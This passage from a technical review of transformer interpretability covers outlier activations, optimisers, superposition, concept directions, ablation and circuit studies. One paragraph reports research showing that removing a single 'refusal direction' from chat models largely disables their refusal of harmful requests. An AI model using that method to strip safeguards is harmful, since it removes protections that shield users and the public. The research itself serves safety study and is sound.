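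The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3. If only one of 1,280 coordinates differs from zero, the kurtosis is nearly 1,280. The model's hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they described the same states in randomly rotated axes.

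Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. They trained a model with a normalisation step that treats every direction alike, and the outliers were as strong as before. They also rotated this model after training. Its loss, about 3.02, changed by less than it would if the model were trained with a different random seed. The limited precision of computer arithmetic therefore doesn't make the trained model depend on its axes.

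They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the blocks. When all the blocks shared one rotation, the hidden state had a kurtosis of 3, but the outliers reappeared in the axes the blocks computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, only slight traces of outliers remained. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many blocks work in the same axes, and a model can learn equally well without them.

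Elhage and colleagues suspected that the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, was the cause, but did not prove it. Most language models use Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This makes the direction of the update depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, whatever the axes. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it changes both weights equally. If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam moves only along the new first axis, which changes the original weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

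*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this on pairs of small transformers learning to add numbers. The two models in each pair computed the same function at the start, but the weights inside their attention heads differed by a rotation. With plain gradient descent, they kept computing the same function apart from rounding errors. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair separated by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. Singh didn't rotate the hidden state or measure its outliers, so the results confirm that Adam depends on the axes but not that it creates the outliers.

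*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, compares the effects of Adam and plain gradient descent on outliers, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, and attributes the outliers to Adam. *S2D* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 in models trained with Adam and stayed much lower in those trained with gradient descent.

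*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* suggests how Adam keeps a few coordinates large. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients on the weights that feed the largest coordinates were about 100 times too weak to counteract this shrinkage, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough.

Which coordinates become large seems to depend on chance, as the two published copies of BERT already suggested. In three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, the three largest coordinates on the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run that the researchers followed in detail, the coordinates that ended up largest were in the top three from about step 4,000 of 143,000.

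Adam does work better with some axes for the weights than with others. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 learned significantly worse with Adam after a rotation that mixed all its weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found less harm from rotating each layer's weights separately. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) showed that in simple classification problems, even a small rotation of the data can reverse Adam's advantage over gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models learned normally, which fits these results because those models rotated only the hidden state and left the weights in their usual axes.

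### Training with other optimisers

If Adam causes the outliers, a model trained with an optimiser that works the same way whatever the axes should not have them. One candidate is Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once. Singh proved that if the axes are rotated, Muon's updates rotate with them.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using the Muon optimiser, RMSNorm with a single scaling factor instead of one per coordinate, and a learned matrix after the token lookup table. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. When quantised to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers result from how people train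 language models, although these results don't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimisers by training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured the ratio of the largest to the median value entering the final matrix. Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo had the highest, even though Singh's analysis places it among the optimisers that ignore the axes. Higher learning rates also increased the ratio for every optimiser. An optimiser's dependence on the axes therefore can't be the only cause of large values, unless the Shampoo used here differed from the version Singh analysed.

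*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, so the optimiser is no longer limited to research prototypes. Repeating the masking experiments on models trained with Muon would show whether the extreme dependence on a few coordinates comes from transformers in general or from training them with Adam.

### Neurons have fixed axes

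The choice of axes is arbitrary for the hidden state but not for the neurons in a feed-forward block. The block applies a nonlinear function such as SiLU to each neuron separately, and this doesn't commute with rotation.

This is easy to check with ReLU, a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) with a two-dimensional Hadamard matrix, we get (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the block computes.

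Quantisation methods have to work around this. QuaRot rotates the neurons' activations only after the nonlinear step, repeats this every time the model runs, and builds the reverse rotation into the output matrix. Even after rotation, a large spike can make the values hard to round accurately. *SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a token in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B on which one of 11,008 neurons has an activation of 1,510. A Hadamard rotation turns this spike into a shift of +14.4 or −14.4 in every coordinate, which splits the values into two separate clusters. *SignRot* solves this by flipping signs so that all the coordinates shift in the same direction.

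A neuron, unlike a hidden coordinate, is therefore a natural unit of the calculation. But it doesn't necessarily have a single meaning, because it may respond to several unrelated patterns.

### More features than dimensions

A model may need to represent far more features of a text than its hidden state has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can do this. They call it superposition, and it works if only a few of the features are present at a time.

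Suppose a model has to store three features in two dimensions. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: *A* = (1, 0), *B* = (−0.5, 0.87) and *C* = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the hidden state and that feature's direction, and replaces a negative result with zero. If only *A* is present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the model correctly reads *A* at full strength and the others as absent. If *A* and *B* are both present, it reads each at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and it reads nothing. The table shows what happens when one feature is present and an experimenter masks a coordinate.

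| Feature present | Nothing masked | First coordinate masked | Second coordinate masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | *A* = 1 | nothing | *A* = 1 |
| *B* | *B* = 1 | *B* = 0.75 | *B* = 0.25, *C* = 0.25 |
| *C* | *C* = 1 | *C* = 0.75 | *B* = 0.25, *C* = 0.25 |

Each coordinate encodes more than one feature. Masking the first erases *A* and weakens *B* and *C*, while masking the second makes *B* and *C* indistinguishable.

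*Toy Models of Superposition* trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were usually present, the networks kept only the two most important, but when each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so features interfere with one another much less. A typical direction in a space of 4,096 coordinates has only 1/4,096 of its squared length in any one of them. Superposition therefore predicts that masking an ordinary coordinate slightly weakens a great many features and destroys none. This fits the finding that the loss of most coordinates barely affects a model's performance. Superposition doesn't predict that a few coordinates should be critical, which constant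 spikes and Adam's bias towards the axes help to explain.

### Concepts that lie along one direction

Suppose a concept lies along the direction from the earlier example, 0.6 times coordinate 12 plus 0.8 times coordinate 907. If the two coordinates are 3 and 4, the direction has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Masking coordinate 12 leaves a value of 3.2, and masking coordinate 907 leaves 1.8. To remove the value completely, we have to subtract the hidden state's component along the direction *v* (a vector of length 1):

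*h*(new) = *h* − (*v*·*h*) *v*

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives the smallest change to the hidden states that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept. The change makes the average hidden state the same for texts with and without the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, removing one suitably chosen direction is enough, although a nonlinear classifier might still detect the concept.

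They also tested whether models use the erased information. Removing the few directions that reveal a word's part of speech from every layer of LLaMA models made the models much worse at predicting text. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, which also supports the idea that masking coordinates of a rotated model would usually do little harm.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for a behaviour in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 chat models, they subtracted the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In the terms used earlier, the direction was necessary for refusal and, with the rest of the network running, sufficient for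 it.

Averages can find directions only for concepts we can label in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, starts from a guess about the steps of a calculation. The researchers run the model on two inputs, rotate both hidden states, copy some of the rotated coordinates from one to the other, and rotate back. They then adjust the rotation until the copying changes the answer as their guess predicts.

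In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied an extension of this method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, as it judged whether a price lay within a given range. They found parts of the rotated hidden state that behaved like intermediate answers to whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper one.

### Can patching a direction mislead?

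Searching over all possible rotations gives researchers a lot of freedom. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes one risk of this, the illusion mentioned earlier.

Patching a direction can change a model's answer only because it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. For example, suppose a block has two activations. The first is −1 for Rome and 1 for Paris, but has no effect on the output. The second is normally always 0, but the model would answer "Paris" if it became positive. The activations are therefore (−1, 0) in the Rome run and (1, 0) in the Paris run, and their values along the direction (0.71, 0.71) are −0.71 and 0.71. Patching the Rome run to match the Paris value along this direction adds 1 to both activations. This gives (0, 1), so the answer changes to Paris. But copying both activations from the Paris run gives (1,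 0), which leaves the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Patching one direction in a feed-forward block changed the model's answer, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores. They also described a direction in the hidden state that passed their checks, so they don't reject patching directions altogether.

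In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the term also covers explanations most researchers would accept. They also argue that the examples found in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The design of GPT-2 small gives some support to the first objection. Its feed-forward blocks convert 3,072 neuron activations into 768 hidden coordinates, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. A direction learned from neuron activations will almost always contain some of these, even if it reflects a real concept. But that doesn't explain why the effect should mostly vanish when researchers remove the part that doesn't affect the output. If a patch stops working after that correction,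 or if copying the whole activation has no effect, the direction is poor evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer.

### Few coordinates or few directions

Producing a whole text seems to need many directions, even though a single concept may need only one. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) describes a hobby experiment on Llama-3-8B. tailcalled collected the vectors from all layers and tokens of a short text, found the directions in which they were largest, and let the blocks write only along the first *n* of these. The model predicted the text as well as usual once *n* reached 1,886 of the 4,096 possible directions.

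The experiment then covered 1,291 texts generated by the model. Even the least-used direction was involved in about half of them, so no direction seemed specific to a single subject. This is weak evidence against specialised directions, because tailcalled ranked directions by size and combined all the layers. A ranking by importance might have needed far fewer directions, and a direction that matters in one layer could mean something else in another.

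Saying that a skill or fact depends on "few dimensions" can mean that it depends on a few coordinates or on a few directions. Anything confined to three coordinates also lies in three directions, but a single direction can involve all 4,096 coordinates. Evidence for concept directions therefore doesn't support Roh and colleagues' claim that individual coordinates specialise in subjects.

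## Can one skill be disabled while others survive?

If a part of a model specialises in one skill, removing it should harm that skill and spare the others. Researchers have reported this pattern for neurons, attention heads and larger groups of weights. But a skill can also fail first because it is more fragile than the rest.

In the imaginary machine that does sums and names capital cities, the arithmetic chip might need five volts and the memory for capitals only three. If a fault in the power supply lowers the voltage to four, the machine can no longer do sums but still names capitals. The power supply serves the whole machine, but an engineer might conclude from this fault that it does arithmetic.

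The usual remedy is to look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part stops the sums and spares the capitals, and removing another does the reverse. Fragility alone can't explain both results. The idea comes from the study of brain injuries. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) notes that damage to language regions in the left hemisphere can severely impair language and leave formal reasoning intact.

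A double dissociation shows that two tests depend on different parts of the model, but the tests may differ in more than the skill they are named after. For example, one may require a page of working and the other a single-letter answer.

### Twelve neurons and eight tests

He and colleagues wanted to shrink mixture-of-experts models, so they needed a measure of how important each neuron is. For a neuron with input vectors *g* and *u* and output vector *w*, the score is:

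*s* = ( |∂*L*/∂*g*|² + |∂*L*/∂*u*|² + |∂*L*/∂*w*|² ) / *d*

*L* is the model's loss on a text, *d* is the number of hidden coordinates, and each term is the sum of the squared gradients of the weights in one vector. The score is an average over 128 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The squared gradients come from a quantity called Fisher information. If one weight changes by a small amount *δ*, the model's predicted probabilities shift by an amount roughly proportional to *δ*² times the weight's average squared gradient.

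The score tends to be higher for neurons with large activations. The gradients for *w* are proportional to the neuron's activation *a*, so the last term grows with *a*².

He and colleagues then masked the twelve highest-scoring neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE. They give the model's total as 1.35 million neurons, but the paper's appendix gives 2.03 million, which matches the model's 24 layers of 60 experts with 1,408 neurons each. The last column of the table shows a separate experiment in which they removed 4.88% of the neurons.

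| Test | Required answer | Intact | Twelve neurons masked | Shared 4.88% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Worked solution | 35.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | Worked solution | 13.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Program | 32.6% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | Program | 24.6% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | Short answer | 30.7% | 23.6% | 0.2% |
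| MMLU (exams in English) | One letter | 59.3% | 53.4% | 5.1% |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | One letter | 59.3% | 57.4% | 0.0% |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | One letter | 60.7% | 59.3% | 0.0% |

The twelve neurons do not seem to be specific to mathematics. Disabling them lowered programming scores too, and HumanEval scores fell almost as much as mathematics scores. Scores on the knowledge tests fell far less.

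He and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the length of the answers and link it to the attention sink. The twelve neurons have average activations 7 to 450 times the median, which they compare to a milder form of massive activations. Masking the neurons also weakened the attention sink. In layers 7 to 17, the share of attention going to the first token fell by about 70%, from 0.32–0.44 to 0.07–0.18. They argue that a weaker sink makes each prediction less stable, which harms long solutions more than single-letter answers.

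The damaged model's answers support this explanation. He and colleagues sorted all 1,319 GSM8K answers by type. Proper multi-step reasoning fell from 60.0% of answers to 4.2%, while copies of the question, some garbled, rose from 4.1% to 31.1%. Another 7.5% were empty. Ten answers counted as correct, but only because a number copied from the question happened to match the right answer. If the model had lost only the ability to multiply, it would probably still have written solutions, but with wrong numbers in them.

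They also suggest that performance on knowledge tests survived because those tests rely on different neurons. They compared the highest-scoring half of the neurons for each test. Two random halves would share 50% of their neurons. GSM8K shares 65.3% with MATH and between 53.8% and 59.7% with the knowledge tests. But this overlap can't explain why HumanEval collapsed while MMLU lost only six points, because GSM8K shares slightly more neurons with MMLU (59.7%) than with HumanEval (59.3%). Answer length fits these results better, though not perfectly, since MBPP also requires writing programs and kept more than two thirds of its score.

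The 4.88% in the last column is the share of neurons that were in the top half for all eight tests. It would be only about 0.4% if the eight halves were unrelated. Removing these neurons ruined performance on every test, much as removing Qin and colleagues' critical units did. MMLU fell far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must rarely have produced a valid letter. Removing a similar number of neurons that were in the bottom half for every test did little harm overall, although MATH still fell from 13.0% to 8.7%.

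He et al. note that they didn't mask another twelve neurons with equally large activations for comparison. Removing any such group might weaken the attention sink and disrupt long answers in the same way, whatever the neurons contribute to mathematics.

### Separating the skill from the format

Testing each skill in both formats would settle the question. Mathematics would also be tested with multiple-choice questions, and knowledge with requests for a full written answer, such as a paragraph on the causes of the First World War. The table shows what each explanation predicts after the twelve neurons are masked.

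| Test | If the neurons hold mathematics | If they support long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one letter | Fails | Survives |
| Mathematics, worked solution | Fails | Fails |
| Knowledge, one letter | Survives | Survives |
| Knowledge, written paragraph | Survives | Fails |

The written knowledge test would need answers longer than one word, because an answer such as "Rome" is hardly longer than a multiple-choice letter. The multiple-choice mathematics questions would also have to be easy enough for the intact model to solve without writing out any working. If it were already guessing, the test could not show a loss of skill.

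### Finding a few attention heads among a thousand

The best evidence for parts that specialise in mathematics comes from attention heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that a model needs for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. Testing the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time is slow, so they switched off random groups of heads and worked out from the results which ones mattered.

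For GSM8K, they ran 100 tests on this model with about 20 heads off in each, so every head was off in about two tests. They then looked for the values of *b* and *x* that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *b* − Σⱼ *Φᵢⱼxⱼ*)² / 2*m* + *λ* Σⱼ |*xⱼ*|

Here *yᵢ* is the accuracy in test *i*, *m* is the number of tests, and *b* is the accuracy with every head on. *Φᵢⱼ* is 1 if head *j* was off in test *i* and 0 otherwise, and *xⱼ* is the effect of switching that head off. The first term favours values that fit the tests. A hundred tests can't determine 1,024 unknowns, so many sets of values would fit equally well. The second term favours the sets in which most heads have no effect. This method is called compressed sensing.

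Suppose a model with four heads scores 78% with all of them on, 50% with heads 1 and 2 off, 50% with heads 2 and 3 off, and 78% with heads 3 and 4 off. Turning off head 2 might lower the score by 28 points, with the other heads having no effect. Or turning off heads 1 and 3 might lower it by 28 points each, and turning off head 4 might raise it by 28. Both explanations fit, but the absolute effects add up to 28 in the first and 84 in the second, so the method selects head 2.

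The calculation assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up, which is only roughly true. It still did well against an exhaustive search, which needed 5,120 tests to find five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 55.4 points. The calculation needed 100 tests to find five whose removal lowered it by 48.4 points.

The next table shows average accuracy before and after Bair and colleagues switched off the five heads that they had found for each skill.

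| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | 32.2% → 25.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | 46.2% → 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | 58.4% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | 53.6% → 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | 37.6% → 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | 36.0% → 0.0% |

Removing the attention heads for swearing made the models produce 22% to 80% fewer swear words, and removing those for rhyming lowered rhyming scores by 17 to 33 points. General ability, measured as the average of four multiple-choice tests, never fell by more than 3.7 points.

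Two controls make these results more convincing. Switching off five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by only 6 points on average. Replacing the five mathematics heads' outputs with their averages lowered the score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 when they were set to zero. So the useful part of these heads' output mostly varies with the input, unlike the massive activations, which can be replaced with constants without hurting performance.

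Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly, but their figures don't show a steady trend. The Llama models, from smallest to largest, lost 69%, 62% and 52% of their mathematics score. All three Llama models lost about a fifth of their programming score, while the Qwen models lost over 90% of theirs, so model family seems to matter more than size.

### Are the mathematics heads really for mathematics?

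The format problem applies here too. GSM8K, MBPP, swearing and rhyming all require the model to write text, while the four tests of general ability are multiple choice, so a head that helped only with writing could produce the same pattern.

Bair and colleagues also used a set of bare arithmetic problems, which they class as multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K reduced the arithmetic score from 85.3% to 25.1%, while MMLU fell only from 68.0% to 67.5%. Results for the 3B model were similar. These heads therefore matter for mathematics even when the model doesn't have to write a long solution. Two heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for most of the loss on GSM8K. Earlier work had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

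In the smallest Llama model, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%. Those heads may help the model read word problems or write solutions, but they don't seem to do the calculation.

This is still only half of a double dissociation. The published breakdown by test has no programming scores for models without their mathematics heads, and no mathematics scores for models without their programming heads. The list of five heads is also less stable than it looks. With 100 tests, the two top-ranked heads included, on average, only one of the two heads whose individual removal has the largest effect.

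Bair and colleagues also set aside a few "universal" heads before reporting the results because these heads are important for several skills. Removing one such head from Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2% and its MMLU score from 68.0% to 23.2%, but hardly changed the measured amount of swearing. Removing only the top-ranked swearing head cut swearing by 82% and general ability by 0.2 points. Together, these results show a double dissociation between swearing and answering exam questions. However, the swearing test has only 12 prompts and counts swear words. Removing universal heads often makes a model repeat itself, and a model that repeats one swear word might still score well.

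The clearest double dissociation in the data is in Llama-3.2-1B, between two heads in its first layer.

| Head removed | GSM8K | MBPP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 32.2% | 45.9% | 38.1% |
| Head 31 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 46.3% | 32.0% |
| Head 22 | 34.0% | 31.4% | 24.6% | 38.0% |

The model answered the school science questions in ARC-Challenge just as well without head 22. This counts against calling head 22 a knowledge head and head 31 a reasoning head, as someone might from the first three scores alone. Bair and colleagues suspect that heads like head 22 handle a format rather than a subject. Testers usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, and ARC by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, so head 22 may help the model match a letter to an answer. Therefore, even if disabling one head lowers only the first of two test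 scores and disabling another lowers only the second, the heads may not separate the skills the tests are supposed to measure.

### Looking for a language region

People can lose language and keep the ability to reason, so researchers have looked for a similar division in language models. Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a "core linguistic region", a set of weights whose removal harmed a model's performance in many languages. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a technique from brain imaging to select the units whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of made-up words, and found that zeroing these units harmed the model's performance.

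*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) criticises both studies. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether removing the weights harmed language more than other abilities, so the region could be one that all the model's abilities depend on. The second study's method tends to select outlier units, because their very large activations also differ widely between any two kinds of text. Zeroing these units can wreck a model even if they have nothing to do with language.

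Comparing the chosen units with random ones tests whether removing any units in such numbers would do as much harm. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this comparison on a grammar test. Removing the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered the score by 5.34 points, compared with 0.97 for random units. Removing 5% lowered it by 15.17 points for the chosen units and 12.72 for random ones, so most of the harm at that level came from how many units were removed rather than which ones. Random units are an incomplete control, though, because a random sample will contain few units with unusually large activations. A better comparison would use units with activations as large as those of the chosen units.

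Individual languages are easier to compare, because the same kind of test works for each. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports the effects of removing the neurons most selective for Chinese and, separately, those most selective for English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five show a full double dissociation.

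A weaker test gave a positive result in every model. It measures how much more Chinese is harmed than English when the Chinese neurons are disabled, and adds how much more English is harmed than Chinese when the English neurons are disabled. If any damage harmed Chinese more by a fixed amount, that amount would raise the first number, lower the second and cancel out. The positive total therefore suggests some real specialisation. But the pattern changed when the researchers picked the neurons using a different measure of importance, and the paper concludes only that most models have some language-specific structure that can be located.

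### Language, logic, physics and other people

Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, with five that use language for something else, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives misleading input. They studied five models with two to eight billion parameters.

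The circuits did not separate into one group for language-form tasks and another for the other tasks. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two language-form tasks and 0.11 between a language-form task and one of the other tasks. Every circuit included all the feed-forward blocks.

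A different measure partly supported a division between the two groups of tasks. When Hanna and colleagues ran one task using another task's circuit, a circuit for language form recovered a median of 11% of the performance on other language-form tasks. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, it recovered only 1% to 5%. But even at 11%, a circuit for one language-form task is nearly useless for another.

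Han and colleagues found a much sharper division in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning, and reasoning about other people. Each problem has two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated a neuron's importance from its activation *a* on each version:

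importance = (*a* on the first version − *a* on the second) × ∂*M*/∂*a*

*M* is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the versions and influences the answer. The top 0.1% of neurons for each task were tested on the other 45 tasks by replacing their activations with those from the other version of the problem. This is a form of activation patching, so constants such as the first-token spike stay in place, but masking and mean replacement gave similar results.

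| Neurons taken from | Average loss on other tasks in the same group | Average loss on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Each group depends mainly on its own neurons, so these are double dissociations. Answer length can't explain them, because in every task the model predicts what comes next, and none requires a long solution. The models also seem to lose particular abilities. They made grammatical mistakes but still reasoned well without their language neurons, and they wrote good English but drew the wrong conclusions without their physical reasoning neurons.

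Similar tasks within a group may account for some of the effect. Nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and several differ only in whether the sum has two numbers or three. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template. Han and colleagues also measured importance only at the last token before the answer, where some neurons may simply favour a type of answer, such as a number. Some of their results partly answer these objections. Sums in digits and sums in words relied on many of the same neurons, and so did arithmetic and code. If shared vocabulary were the whole explanation, the three kinds of reasoning should also have separated from one another in GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, but only language separated from the rest.

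The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Hanna and colleagues included nearly everything a task needs, much of which many tasks share, while Han and colleagues kept only the neurons with the most influence on each answer. Large models do seem to have neurons that matter much more for one kind of problem than for another, but there are many of them. The top 0.1% for a single task contains between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

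## How few parts are enough to perform or learn a task?

Han and colleagues removed a model's ability to do arithmetic by altering a few thousand neurons or fewer. The rest of the model was still running, so their result doesn't show whether those neurons could do arithmetic on their own. To test that, researchers such as Hanna and colleagues keep only a small set of parts, called a circuit, and replace the rest. Other researchers measure how few numbers a model must adjust to learn a new task. Both approaches have produced very small figures, but a figure such as "200 neurons" or "13 parameters" can be misleading unless we know what the rest of the model was doing.

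### Keeping a few parts and replacing the rest

A keep-only test needs a measure *m* of the behaviour. For a sentence beginning "The parents", this could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The experimenter sets everything outside the circuit to its average activation. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit kept) − *m*(nothing kept)) / (*m*(everything kept) − *m*(nothing kept))

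Suppose "are" leads by 4 in the intact model, by 0 when every part is at its average, and by 3.6 when only the circuit is active. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9.

A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit and keeps everything else, so a low value is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness can reveal spare parts that the circuit leaves out. In the imaginary machine with two arithmetic chips, a circuit containing only one chip has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other chip takes over when that one is replaced.

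Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model had to choose the right form of a verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers estimated each neuron's influence from 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures.

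Circuits built from the coordinates that feed-forward blocks write to were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. The proposed explanation is that neurons have fixed axes and the blocks' outputs don't.

However, 200 neurons can't handle grammar alone. Arora and colleagues replaced only neuron activations with averages, so all the attention heads kept working. The averages also preserved whatever the test sentences had in common, along with constants such as the first-token spike. The 200 neurons therefore supply the information that distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one, in a model that otherwise still works. The circuit is also complex, since preserving 80% of the behaviour required keeping about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons.

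They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, including two for Texas. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing one neuron in layer 23, which responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions. These tests show that the neurons influence the answer, but they don't show that 23 or 257 neurons could answer the question by themselves.

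### Keeping a few directions in GPT-2 Small

An attention head may do several jobs at once, so a whole head can be too coarse a unit. Singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix into a sum of simple terms:

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term, called a singular direction, measures how strongly the input points along *u*, multiplies that value by *σ*, and outputs the product along *v*.

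In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave each singular direction in GPT-2 Small a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They adjusted these settings to turn off as many directions as possible while keeping the predictions close to the intact model's. In most matrices, they filled in for the directions they turned down with values from an altered version of the prompt. One task was to complete "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry".

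| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, reduced | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with the right name | 8.7% | 79% | 70% | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 77% | 75% | 0.86 |
| Completing with a later year | 4.8% | not given | not given | 0.33 |

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the reduced model gives the same answer as the intact one. The low figure for years is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the two models can give different answers that are both correct. If a treaty began in 1314, for example, 1328 and 1340 are both acceptable end years.

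The chosen directions reproduced the intact model's predictions much better than the same number of random directions, or of those with the largest *σ*. But the 9% kept for the name task still amounts to about 3,200 directions, out of the roughly 37,000 that the decomposition gives across all of GPT-2 Small's heads and feed-forward blocks. Keeping only those 3,200 also lowered accuracy by nine points.

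The decomposition shows that a head can combine several functions. Head 6 in layer 9, which earlier researchers described as copying names, has one direction that separates names from actions and another that responds strongly to names. A third direction gives the first token a score 20 to 25 times higher than any other token's. Masking the whole head would remove all three functions.

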